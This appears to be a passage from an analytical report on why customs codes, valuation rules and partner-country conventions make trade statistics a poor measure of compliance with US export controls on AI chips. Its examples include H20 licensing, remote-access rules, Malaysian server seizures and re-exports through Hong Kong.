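A product's export-control status can also change while its customs code stays the same. The first US controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections allowed it to sell them in China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped the connection test, which brought both products under control. No customs code changed to reflect this, so import statistics from that winter do not show when the new controls began.

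The H20 became a controlled product without any change to the published thresholds. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In May, the H20's status could therefore not be determined correctly from its TPP and performance density alone.

### One code, controlled and uncontrolled goods

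De Soyres and colleagues use a basket of three codes (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30), which gives a rough idea of how much other trade the codes for AI hardware include. The basket leaves out laptops (8471.30), which would swamp the AI hardware, and chips (8542.31), a code that AI processors share with many others. Adding the three codes together also partly corrects for countries choosing different codes for the same board.

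World imports in the basket averaged about $23 billion a month in 2022, before the AI boom, according to monthly data from de Soyres and colleagues. In July 2025 they were $49.8 billion. If trade in ordinary goods under these codes had stayed at the 2022 level, it would have made up a little under half of the July 2025 total, and AI hardware would have made up the rest.

That estimate depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is February 2023, when imports in the basket fell to $16.4 billion, the share of ordinary goods in July 2025 drops to about a third.

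There are other reasons to treat the 2022 level as only a rough guide:

- Some of the 2022 trade was already AI hardware. In the list of computing clusters that the Federal Reserve authors use, US capacity more than doubled between January and December of that year.
- Trade in ordinary servers and parts doesn't stay flat. Companies may have postponed ordinary servers to pay for AI ones, or replaced old machines at higher prices.
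- Some goods count more than once. A GPU board that enters Mexico under 8473.30 and then enters the United States inside a server under 8471.50 adds to world imports both times. Mexico's imports in the basket were $3.5 billion in July 2025, against an average of $1.3 billion a month in 2022.
- Buyers brought some purchases forward in early 2025, which de Soyres and colleagues describe as frontloading.

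These points make it hard to say even whether the estimate is too high or too low. De Soyres and colleagues write that the three-code basket may understate AI trade, because some AI products fall under other codes, but may also overstate it, because the three codes include non-AI goods. The basket omits, for example, loose GPU packages and separately shipped network switches.

"AI-related" is also a wider category than "controlled". An H20 server bound for China in early 2025 was AI hardware by any definition, but its exporter didn't need a licence under the thresholds. The basket's growth since 2022 is therefore some evidence of AI investment, but it doesn't measure trade in controlled chips.

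China's figures show how this can mislead. China and Hong Kong's imports of goods in the basket jumped from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March. Lawful stockpiling ahead of new restrictions and tariffs could account for much of the jump, since the H20 was still on open sale that month and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in late April. An observer might have suspected large-scale smuggling from the total alone. The imports could have included smuggled H100s, but the total is not evidence that they did.

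A broader set of customs codes would match export-control categories even less closely. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes by whether the goods go into AI infrastructure. US imports of the selected goods grew by 73 percent from 2023, against 3 percent for all other goods. This method is good for measuring AI's effect on the US economy, but for tracing controlled chips it adds more goods that chip export controls do not cover, such as cooling equipment.

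### One category, several codes

Neither 3A090 nor 4A090 corresponds to a single customs code. A loose 3A090.a chip has one customs code, but once it is soldered to a card, the card and any server or rack that holds it become 4A090 items, each classified under the customs code for that type of product.

Some products that contain a 3A090 chip already have another export-control number, for instance because they also encrypt data. These products keep that number with ".z" added, as in 5A992.z. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists seven .z numbers for hardware and two for software. One accelerator design can therefore appear under several control numbers and several customs codes, and the two sets of categories do not match.

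To track everything in 4A090, an analyst has to add up every code in which its goods might appear, but each extra code brings in more uncontrolled goods. Adding 8542.31, for example, would pick up loose AI chips along with every other kind of processor. No set of six-digit codes covers all the controlled goods without mixing them with a large volume of uncontrolled ones.

### Conditions that no customs code records

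If every country created a customs code for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, trade statistics would show where those chips went. They still would not show which shipments needed a licence, because several US controls depend on the buyer or the intended use.

The oldest of these is the buyer's headquarters. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement applies even when the company receives the chips somewhere else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated it in guidance dated 31 May. If two data centers in the same industrial park import identical servers, one shipment may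 need a licence while the other doesn't, because only one of the owners has a parent company in Shanghai. Trade statistics count both servers in the same total.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced other conditions. It replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 percent of what customers in the United States have received for use there. The buyer must also have procedures to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.

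Trade statistics cannot show whether the volume cap is met, even though the cap compares two quantities, because it applies to each product separately and a customs code for boards combines hundreds of products. The statistics also leave out sales that never cross a border.

#### The rule of 19 November 2026

The clearest case is a US rule on foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. These companies can use controlled chips over the internet without importing them. BIS had long treated such remote use as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

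The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this route. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to give "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, in either a single data center or several linked ones that share their work.

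The threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The number is far smaller with newer hardware. Each GB300 rack has a TPP of about 4.3 million at the dense 4-bit speed that Nvidia publishes, so three racks are enough.

In a hypothetical example, a company in Japan imports 1,000 H100s in 2025 and rents them to local universities. In 2027 it starts renting 800 of them to a customer based in Beijing instead. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12,665,600, so the company needs a licence for the change. But the chips stay in Japan, so nobody files a customs declaration, and Japan's trade statistics still show only the lawful import from 2025.

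Whether a licence is needed also depends on what the chips are used for. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so the same 800 chips could serve the same Beijing customer without a licence if they ran only such systems. Data centers that already supplied significant computing power before the rule have 90 days from its effective date to obtain a licence. Their existing arrangements may become unlawful after that, again without any goods moving.

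Another part of the rule is easier to compare with trade statistics because it depends on the destination, which customs declarations include. It requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. But the rule exempts chips for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. A large recorded flow of servers to Malaysia could therefore be fully compliant, and an analyst would need the buyers' names to check whether it was.

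Customs data may support a claim about how many chips are in China. People often confuse that number with how much computing power Chinese companies have, which the data can't show because those companies may be remotely using chips in Japan or Malaysia.

### Attempts to join the two systems

Governments have tried several ways around the mismatch. They can publish a table that links customs codes to export-control categories, write the controls in customs codes, or add performance figures to the tariff.

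#### Correlation tables

The European Commission publishes a correlation table that links entries on the EU's list of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to EU customs codes. An exporter who declares goods under a linked code has to either give an export authorization or state that the goods are not on the control list. The exporter has to check which applies, because a linked code can also cover goods that are not controlled.

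Most links in such a table are many-to-many, for the reasons above. Suppose exporters at a hypothetical port file 10,000 declarations a month under 8473.30, of which 200 cover controlled accelerators. A table that links 8473.30 to 4A090 would flag all 10,000, and 9,800 of those flags would be false. If officers inspected 1 percent of the flagged shipments at random, they could expect to open two that contain controlled accelerators. The table can also miss a controlled machine if the exporter declares it under a code that nobody linked to its control category.

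In their 2016 *Strategic Trade Review* article, *Rating Correlations Between Customs Codes and Export Control Lists*, Renaud Chatelus and Pete Heine proposed rating how closely customs codes correspond to export-control entries, because a bare list gives a near-certain match the same weight as a remote one. Ratings would help officers decide where to look first. For AI boards, though, even a carefully assigned rating would be poor at six digits, because the code contains no information about speed.

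A table correlating customs codes with export-control categories takes little work to produce and requires no change to either legal system. It gives outside researchers a defensible list of codes to start from, but it can't show how much of the trade value recorded under a code comes from controlled goods.

#### Controls written in customs codes

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, BIS defined some of its new controls by customs code. Exporters needed a licence to send the listed industrial goods to Russia, even if the goods were not on the usual performance-based list. In May 2023 BIS extended the customs-code list to every six-digit code in chapters 84, 85 and 90, which cover AI chips and servers as well as household appliances such as dishwashers.

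The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also agreed on a shorter list of 50 six-digit codes, the Common High Priority List, for goods that Russia's weapons makers particularly need. It includes 8542.31 and 8471.50.

Controls of this kind cover exactly the goods in a statistical category, so a bank or shipping company can apply them without an engineer, and a researcher can measure the trade directly. The longer list is also broad enough that a smuggler gains nothing by declaring a GPU board under 8471.80 instead of 8473.30, because goods under either code need a licence.

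Controls written in customs codes stop large amounts of harmless trade. Governments accepted this for Russia because they wanted to cut off most industrial goods anyway, but US policy towards China has been to restrict the fastest chips and let ordinary computer parts through. A control written in the Federal Reserve study's three codes would have covered all $9.4 billion of goods that China and Hong Kong imported under those codes in July 2025.

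#### A tariff with performance figures

The US semiconductor tariff of January 2026 works the other way round, with export-control measures inside the tariff. President Trump's proclamation of 14 January imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips and products that contain them. It took effect the next day, together with the new policy on licences for China. The electronic components trade association ECIA describes the newly licensable chips as similar in grade to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Chips for China must first go through a US laboratory for testing, so the duty would presumably apply when they arrive, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out.

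The proclamation selects these chips from within ordinary customs codes, among them 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. As issued, it applied to products with a logic chip in either of two narrow bands:

| TPP | Total memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over 14,000 and under 17,500 | Over 4,500 and under 5,000 | H200 |
| Over 20,800 and under 21,100 | Over 5,800 and under 6,200 | MI325X |

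The H200 and the H100 have the same TPP, 15,832, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the main version of the H100, which puts that version outside the tariff's bandwidth range. The tariff separates two products that share a six-digit code and fall on the same side of the TPP threshold in 3A090.

An importer declares the usual code plus an additional tariff number that shows whether the duty applies. This is much more precise than a correlation table and doesn't require a new edition of the HS. But the precision depends on the importer's honesty, because an officer can't tell a chip's TPP by looking at it. BIS can ask for more evidence before it grants an export licence. The regulations, as reproduced by the commercial site CustomsMobile, require applicants to state the total TPP of each item and to attach a purchase order.

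The bands also leave out most other AI chips, including faster ones, and the duty creates records only for goods that enter the United States. Performance alone does not determine which of those goods are taxed, because the proclamation exempted chips for several uses, including US data centers. An H200 server bound for a data center in Texas can therefore enter without the duty that applies to an identical server on its way to China.

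## How customs value is set, and why dollars do not count chips

A percentage duty, like the one on H200s, is calculated from the value of the imported goods. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) set that value under a common treaty, the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*, usually called the Customs Valuation Agreement. Statistical offices generally start from the same value, so the treaty largely determines what the dollar figures for AI imports measure. The treaty covers only imports; exporters declare values under their own country's rules, and the import and export values of the same machine can differ.

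### Price first, then the fallbacks

Customs value is normally the transaction value, which is the price the buyer paid or has to pay for the goods "when sold for export to the country of importation", plus certain additions. If one buyer negotiates a discount on an AI server and another doesn't, their identical machines correctly have different customs values.

Some AI hardware crosses a border without a sale, such as when a cloud company moves its own servers from Virginia to a data center it runs in Malaysia. Customs then tries the other valuation methods in order and uses the first one that can be applied.

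| Order | Basis of the value | Applied to the cloud company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price paid or payable | Fails, because nobody bought them for export to Malaysia |
| 2 | Price of identical goods sold to the same country at about the same time | Needs a sale of the same model, made in the same country and in the same condition |
| 3 | Price of similar goods | Allows a different model that does the same job and could replace it commercially |
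| 4 | Resale price in the importing country, less markup, local transport and duties | Needs Malaysian sales to unrelated buyers |
| 5 | Production cost plus the usual profit and expenses | Needs the manufacturer's accounts |
| 6 | Any reasonable means, using data available in the importing country | A flexible version of the methods above |

The importer can ask customs to try method 5 before method 4. If customs finds several prices for identical goods, it must use the lowest. Even under the last method, WTO rules forbid minimum or arbitrary values, so a customs service that suspects traders of understating prices can't impose a floor of, say, $25,000 per GPU.

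### What goes into the price

Large buyers of AI servers may purchase the accelerators themselves and give them to the factory. The factory's invoice then covers only its own parts and labor. Under the agreement, the customs value also includes the value of components that the buyer supplied free or at a reduced price, which customs lawyers call "assists".

Customs value includes engineering and design work that the buyer supplied only if that work was done outside the importing country. If a US cloud company designs an accelerator in California and pays a Taiwanese factory to make it, the US customs value leaves out the design. The price of an Nvidia accelerator, however, includes Nvidia's design costs and profit. A million dollars of imports could therefore represent many more accelerators if they were designed in-house than if they came from Nvidia.

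Customs value also includes the cost of tools that the buyer lends to the factory, and the importer has some choice over when to declare that cost. In the agreement's example, an importer supplies a mould for an order of 10,000 units, of which 1,000 arrive in the first shipment. The importer can ask to spread the mould's cost over all 10,000 units or assign it all to the first 1,000. Identical units can therefore have different declared values in different months.

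The customs value of software can depend on the medium that carries it. Under a 1984 decision, number 4.1 in the World Customs Organization's *Decisions taken by the Committee on Customs Valuation*, countries may value software on a disc or tape at the cost of the disc or tape alone. The decision excludes anything that contains integrated circuits. Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation looks to update decision on valuation* (2014) reports Uruguay's complaint that customs could value the same program at $5 on a CD-ROM and $1,000 on a USB key.

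*Importing software*, by the IBM compliance managers Brouillard and Terwilliger, explains that software the manufacturer installs before shipping is part of a server's customs value, because a server also contains integrated circuits. Suppose the hypothetical $300,000 server needs a $30,000 software licence. If the factory installs the software and includes it in the price, the declared value is $330,000. If the buyer orders the software separately and downloads it in Texas, it doesn't cross the border as goods, so the server's declared value stays at $300,000.

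Under the agreement, customs value also excludes charges for maintenance and technical assistance after import, if the importer can separate them from the price of the goods. A three-year support contract therefore adds to the customs value unless the invoice lists it separately from the hardware.

#### Sales between related companies

Goods sold between related companies can make up most of what large multinationals declare to customs, according to Brouillard and Terwilliger. The WTO's definition of related companies includes a parent and its subsidiary, and any two companies if the same investor holds at least 5 percent of the voting shares in each.

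Customs can accept a price between related companies if the relationship didn't influence it. The importer can show, for example, that the seller sets prices for unrelated buyers in the same way, or that the price covers all costs plus the firm's typical profit. The importer can also show that the price is close to one customs has already accepted in a sale to an unrelated buyer.

Even a fair internal price can be well below what the final customer pays. A Taiwanese manufacturer might sell a server to its US sales company for $270,000, and the sales company might then sell it to a data center for $330,000. If customs accepts the internal price, the US import record will show $270,000. Taiwan's export record should match, so a mirror comparison would show no discrepancy even though both figures are $60,000 below what the data center paid.

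### Freight is too small to explain large gaps

The agreement lets each country decide whether customs value includes the cost of transport and insurance to its border. Trade statistics usually record exports at their value at the exporter's border (FOB, "free on board") and imports with freight and insurance included (CIF, "cost, insurance and freight"). A United Nations note on valuation confirms that merchandise trade statistics use CIF for imports, while balance of payments accounts remove the freight and insurance.

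China, Taiwan, Malaysia and the European Union follow this convention. Canada and Australia value imports without international freight. The United States publishes both figures. Its customs value excludes freight and insurance, and adding "import charges" gives the CIF value, according to the U.S. International Trade Administration's *Import and Export Terms*. The customs value follows the WTO definition, according to Dickerson (2007), *U.S. Valuation of Imports*, a Census Bureau presentation to a UN expert group. It is normally the better figure for comparing US imports with another country's exports.

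The difference between the two US figures gives the actual freight margin for each code, but only as an average over AI servers and everything else the code covers. A rough calculation suggests that the margin for an AI server is small. An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms, or perhaps 170 in its crate. At an assumed air freight rate of $8 per kilogram, shipping the crated server costs $1,360. Adding $600 for insurance brings the total to $1,960, or about 0.7 percent of a $300,000 server. Tripling the freight rate would still leave the margin below 2 percent.

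Actual mirror gaps can be far larger. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.94 billion of imports from Taiwan under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded only $3.86 billion of exports, according to the Federal Reserve data. A 2 percent freight margin would account for $77 million of the $5.08 billion gap. Because freight raises the importer's figure, it makes a gap harder to explain when the exporter recorded more than the importer.

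### One server with two supply arrangements

Suppose a factory in Mexico, instead of the one near Taipei, assembles the invented $300,000 server. The eight accelerators come from Taiwan and cost $240,000. The factory charges another $60,000 for the remaining parts and its work, then ships the server to Texas. These figures exclude freight. In one version, the factory buys the accelerators; in the other, the Texas company buys them and has them sent to the factory free of charge.

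| Declaration | Factory buys the accelerators | Customer supplies the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports to Mexico | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Mexico's imports from Taiwan | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Mexico's exports to the United States | $300,000 | $300,000 in full, or $60,000 if the exporter copies its invoice |
| US imports from Mexico | $300,000 | $300,000, of which $60,000 is on the invoice |

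When the customer supplies the accelerators, the factory has no purchase price to declare to Mexican customs. Customs could use the price the Texas company paid or fall back on the price of identical boards, and either price should be about $240,000.

Mistakes are likely in valuing the finished server. The US importer has to add the accelerators' $240,000 to the factory's $60,000 bill, but the valuation agreement doesn't require the Mexican exporter to do the same. If the exporter declares only the invoice amount, a mirror gap of $240,000 appears even though no chips are missing. If the importer also forgets to add the $240,000, both records show $60,000 and neither includes the accelerators' value.

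#### Counting the same chips twice

In the first version, the two import records add up to $540,000 for a server worth $300,000. Both records include the accelerators' $240,000 value, first when they enter Mexico under 8473.30 and again when they enter the US inside a server under 8471.50. Anyone who converted both values into a number of chips would count 16 accelerators instead of eight.

How much this inflates the three-code basket depends on assembly countries such as Mexico, which de Soyres and colleagues describe as largely assembling high-tech hardware for the US market. Mexico accounted for about 7 percent of the basket's world imports in July 2025. If all of those imports later entered the United States inside other products, this trade alone would inflate the world total by roughly 7 percent. Other assembly countries would add to it.

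Subtracting each country's exports from its imports removes most of the double counting only if both are declared at full value. In the example, Mexico imports $240,000 and exports $300,000, so the calculation correctly shows that no accelerators stayed there. If the exporter declared only its $60,000 invoice, Mexico would seem to have kept $180,000 of AI hardware, and an analyst could suspect a stockpile or diversion when the gap came only from how the exports were declared.

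### Picking out AI servers by unit value

A count of the goods would avoid some of these problems, and many customs codes require one. Others use kilograms or, like Canada's lines for computer parts, have no unit. Even a count is ambiguous, since a tray and a whole rack can each be one piece.

When trade statistics record the number of pieces, dividing the value by that number gives a unit value. An ordinary server might cost $8,000 and an AI server several hundred thousand dollars, so a high average suggests AI hardware. Dividing by weight instead can be useful because the price per kilogram, unlike the price per piece, doesn't jump just because the factory has joined many trays into a rack. A $300,000 AI server weighing about 130 kilograms is worth about $2,300 per kilogram, while an $8,000 server weighing 25 kilograms is worth $320 per kilogram.

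With assumed prices for the two kinds of server, an analyst can estimate how many AI servers a monthly total contains:

AI servers = (V − N × p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

V is the total value, N the number of machines, p₀ the price of an ordinary server and p₁ the price of an AI server. Suppose the record shows 1,000 machines worth $37.2 million. If ordinary servers are priced at $8,000 and AI servers at $300,000, the record implies 100 AI servers. It implies 74 if the AI server price is $400,000, and 170 if it is $180,000. These differences come from p₁ alone, and uncertainty about p₀ could add further error.

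The method needs a narrow code. A public tool from Taiwan's trade administration gave figures only for heading 84.71 as a whole, which combines cheap notebooks with Nvidia's AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out. So many notebooks are shipped that they can keep the average low even when the total includes thousands of AI servers.

#### A test on two Malaysian seizures

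Malaysian customs seized AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport twice in 2026 and reported the value and number of servers each time. The June seizure was 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit ($12.93 million), according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of AI chips* (2026) reports that the October seizure was 30 servers. Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) puts their value at 49.5 million ringgit ($12.1 million).

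The headline of AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) gives the October value in Singapore dollars. Reading it as US dollars would overstate the value of each server by 28 percent.

The table compares the seizures and estimates the number of GPUs in three ways. The two prices per GPU are roughly a manufacturer's price and a smuggler's price for H100 hardware.

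| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Total value | $12.93 million | $12.1 million |
| Value per server | About $180,000 | About $400,000 |
| GPUs at $25,000 each | 517 | 484 |
| GPUs at $50,000 each | 259 | 242 |
| GPUs if each server has eight | 576 | 240 |

An analyst using the unit-value method would have noticed both shipments, because their average values per server are far above the price of an ordinary server. But their total dollar values are almost equal, although the June shipment had 2.4 times as many servers. Converting those totals at one fixed price would therefore make the two seizures look about the same size.

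The October value fits a known black-market price. Journalist Qianer Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for 300 servers with eight H100s each, which is also $400,000 per server. The match doesn't prove the seized servers had H100s, because eight newer GPUs at a lower markup could cost as much.

The June value is harder to interpret because it could reflect eight H100s at a low price, four more expensive GPUs, or an understated invoice. Neither The Standard nor Fortune explains how customs arrived at the values, and officials didn't name the October chips, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). The test also relies on what officers found in the crates. The paperwork for both shipments described the goods as components, so a search of declared server imports would probably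 have missed them.

### From dollars to chips

A GPU's price and computing power both change with each generation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, lists alleged cases with both values and chip counts. In two of them, the manufacturer's price for an H100 was about $25,000. In the largest, a US indictment accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, half of them the newer B200, with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s.

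Dividing the $2.5 billion by the H100 price gives 100,000 chips. That overstates the number of chips by 25 percent and, if each counts as one H100, understates their computing power by 29 percent.

Resale can also change the customs value of chips, because the price on a customs form depends on which sale the importer declares. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In one case on its list, about 2,000 chips cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer and $103 million on resale, so the same chips could enter the statistics at either figure.

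The price an analyst assumes per GPU can determine whether any chips seem to be missing. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those went to China. An analyst who had only the dollar figure and assumed $50,000 per GPU would estimate 92,000 imports and a shortfall of 6,000. At $25,000 per GPU, the estimated shortfall would be 98,000.

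Small shipments are also hard to see. The nonprofit research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the value of one server in the invented example. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, under contracts that covered much more equipment.

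A single US export filing can also cover several kinds of merchandise, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The statistics separate goods with different codes, but a few GPU boards among thousands of ordinary boards under 8473.30 barely change that code's total or average.

These problems affect honest declarations too. Dollar totals still put a rough ceiling on the number of chips imported. If a country's recorded imports total $10 million across all relevant codes, they can't include 1,000 correctly valued H100s at $25,000 each. The ceiling fails if an importer falsely declares a low value.

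Customs officers can challenge a declared value they have reason to doubt, a situation covered by a 1995 decision in the World Customs Organization's list. But less revenue is at stake than with heavily taxed goods, at least in the United States, where Waugh finds that product exemptions have kept tariffs on AI-related goods low. A smuggler may understate the price to conceal what is being shipped rather than to reduce the duty. Under the unit-value method, an AI server declared at $8,000 would be counted as an ordinary server.

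## Which country a shipment is counted against

The correct partner country for a shipment depends on which country is recording it. Suppose the factory near Taipei sells its $300,000 server to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor imports it, stores it for two months and then sells it unchanged to a university in India for $330,000. Taiwan, Singapore and India can all record these sales correctly and still publish figures that don't match.

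Most statistical offices follow a UN manual, *International Merchandise Trade Statistics: Concepts and Definitions 2010* (IMTS 2010). Its basic rule, according to UN Comtrade's *Concepts and definitions of International Merchandise Trade Statistics*, is to count goods whose arrival or departure changes a country's stock of material resources. The table explains the terms for countries and routes. All are standard in trade statistics except the last, billing location, which comes from company accounts.

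| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Country of origin | Where a producer made the goods or last substantially transformed them | Taiwan |
| Country of consignment | The country that dispatched the goods to the importer, ignoring stops where nobody sold them or changed their legal status | Singapore, for India's import |
| Last known destination | The last country to which the goods will go, as far as the exporter knows when they leave | Singapore, if the factory knows only about the distributor |
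| Re-export | An export of foreign goods that had entered a country's recorded imports | The distributor's shipment to India |
| Transit | Passage through a country without entering its recorded trade | None, because the distributor imports the server |
| Billing location | The address to which the seller sends the invoice | Singapore, for the factory's sale |

### How truthful records disagree

Under IMTS 2010, countries should record imports by origin and exports by last known destination. Customs needs the origin of imports because duties often depend on it. An exporter can usually say where goods are going, but may not know who will process or resell them later. Ignoring freight, the server produces these records:

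| Record | Partner country | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's exports | Singapore | $300,000 |
| Singapore's imports | Taiwan | $300,000 |
| Singapore's exports | India | $330,000 |
| India's imports | Taiwan | $330,000 |

Singapore records a $330,000 export to India, but India records no import from Singapore. India records a $330,000 import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records no export to India. The two mirror gaps are equal in size and opposite in sign. OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) calls such patterns "symmetric asymmetries" and treats them as a sign that goods are passing through a third country.

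The same rules produce large gaps in trade data. In 2024, US figures for semiconductor exports to Mexico and Mexico's figures for semiconductor imports from the United States differed by about $10.2 billion. The OECD uses this case to show the effect of re-exports. Chips made in other countries passed through the United States to Mexico, and Mexico counted them as imports from the countries that made them.

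If the Taiwanese factory knows from the start that the server will go to the Indian university, it should declare India as the last known destination. Singapore still records its own export to India, so Taiwan and Singapore together report $630,000 of exports to India for one server. The IMF describes this double counting as a limitation of the last-known-destination rule, because the final importer records the goods only once.

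India could close the gap between its trade figures and Singapore's by also publishing the country of consignment. IMTS 2010 recommends this as a second partner country for imports, but many countries don't report it.

Under the origin rule, if a Malaysian trader re-exports a Taiwanese server to China and everyone declares it honestly, Malaysia records an export to China while China records an import from Taiwan. Anyone searching for diverted chips therefore cannot conclude that the server was hidden just because it is missing from China's recorded imports from Malaysia.

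### What a trading hub records

A free zone is an area where companies can keep or process foreign goods without paying import duty. A bonded warehouse is a building under customs supervision that offers similar treatment. Whether goods in these places count as imports depends on which of two systems the country uses.

Under the general trade system, goods count when they cross the country's border, even if they go straight into a free zone or bonded warehouse. Under the special trade system, goods in a bonded warehouse count only when the owner clears them for use in the country, though some versions also count goods that enter processing zones. IMTS 2010 recommends the general system. The European Union uses the special system for its trade with non-members.

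Suppose a trader brings $20 million of GPU boards into a bonded warehouse, clears $8 million of them for local buyers and sends the other $12 million abroad. Under the general system, the country records imports of $20 million and re-exports of $12 million. Under the special system, it records imports of $8 million and no re-exports. Subtracting re-exports from imports gives $8 million under either system. But the country that supplied the boards recorded $20 million of exports, so a mirror comparison with a special-system country would show $12 million missing.

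Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia all use the general system. The next table shows what their statistics should in principle contain when a Taiwanese server's journey involves one of them.

| What happens in the hub | Hub's trade statistics |
|---|---|
| The server changes planes under one air waybill that covers the whole trip | Nothing |
| A local company imports the server and resells it unchanged abroad | An import and a re-export |
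| A company stores the server in a bonded warehouse, then exports it | An import and a re-export |
| A factory uses imported parts to make a substantially different product | An import of parts and an export of local goods |
| A local office pays the invoice, but the server travels by another route | Nothing |

When cargo changes planes, the airline has a waybill and a cargo manifest, and customs may have copies. Those records don't enter the published trade figures, so an outside researcher can't tell a hub that handled no AI servers from one that handled many in transit.

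Even if a server stops in another country on the way, the Taiwanese exporter should still declare its final destination, so the stop alone doesn't hide it. Someone who wants to keep China out of Taiwan's export record has to declare a false destination or redirect the server after it leaves Taiwan.

Writers on trade also use "transshipment" in different ways. The OECD uses it for goods that never enter a country's customs territory or enter it only temporarily, which trade statistics leave out. Brookings' *China's transshipment of goods to the US* (2025) uses it more broadly, for goods that reach a restricted market through a third country. China's exports to Thailand and Vietnam rose sharply in early 2025, and the commentary treats this as strong circumstantial evidence that Chinese goods were avoiding US tariffs.

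Brookings acknowledges that the figures don't show whether the goods reached the United States. Thai and Vietnamese factories could have bought more Chinese parts, for example, or importers could have built up stocks. Similarly, a surge in AI servers sent to Malaysia is a reason to look for records of onward exports, but it can't establish that the servers left.

#### Hong Kong and the limits of re-export data

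Re-exports make up roughly 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports, according to the OECD, and computers are among the main goods. Mainland China is both a leading source and a leading destination. Nvidia stores "a substantial portion" of its products in Hong Kong and ships them from there, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) warns that export controls could disrupt this distribution. A large flow of Nvidia products through Hong Kong is therefore normal business, even though smugglers also use the city.

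Re-export data are also incomplete. Only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20 percent also give the origin, according to the OECD. Many countries that appear to have no re-exports don't publish them separately.

The OECD tries to correct for this in its Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics. When a country reports the value, origin and destination of a re-export, the OECD reassigns the trade to the producing country. If the origin is missing, it infers the most likely source from other trade patterns. For some hubs it also estimates the value. It then reconciles the exporter's and importer's figures. The OECD estimates that re-exports were about $905 billion in 2024, or 4.0 percent of world merchandise exports, up from 1.5 percent in 1995, though part of the rise comes from better reporting.

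The balanced data suit research on who produces what for whom, but they are a poor choice for finding diverted chips because the corrections remove the gaps an investigator would examine. A smuggler's false destination could end up in a plausible estimate of ordinary trade.

### A Taiwanese rack from Mexico

One country can assign the same rack two origins for two legal purposes. In ruling N359764, on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, CBP considered a rack that a factory in Mexico would assemble from Taiwanese computing trays and parts from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. Workers there would install the trays and the cooling system, add a power module and a network switch, run the cables and test the result.

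For trade remedies, such as the extra US duties on Chinese goods, CBP asked whether the work in Mexico had produced an article with a new "name, character, or use". It decided that the trays give the rack its character because they do the essential processing, and that putting them in a rack did not substantially transform them. The rack's origin for this purpose is therefore Taiwan.

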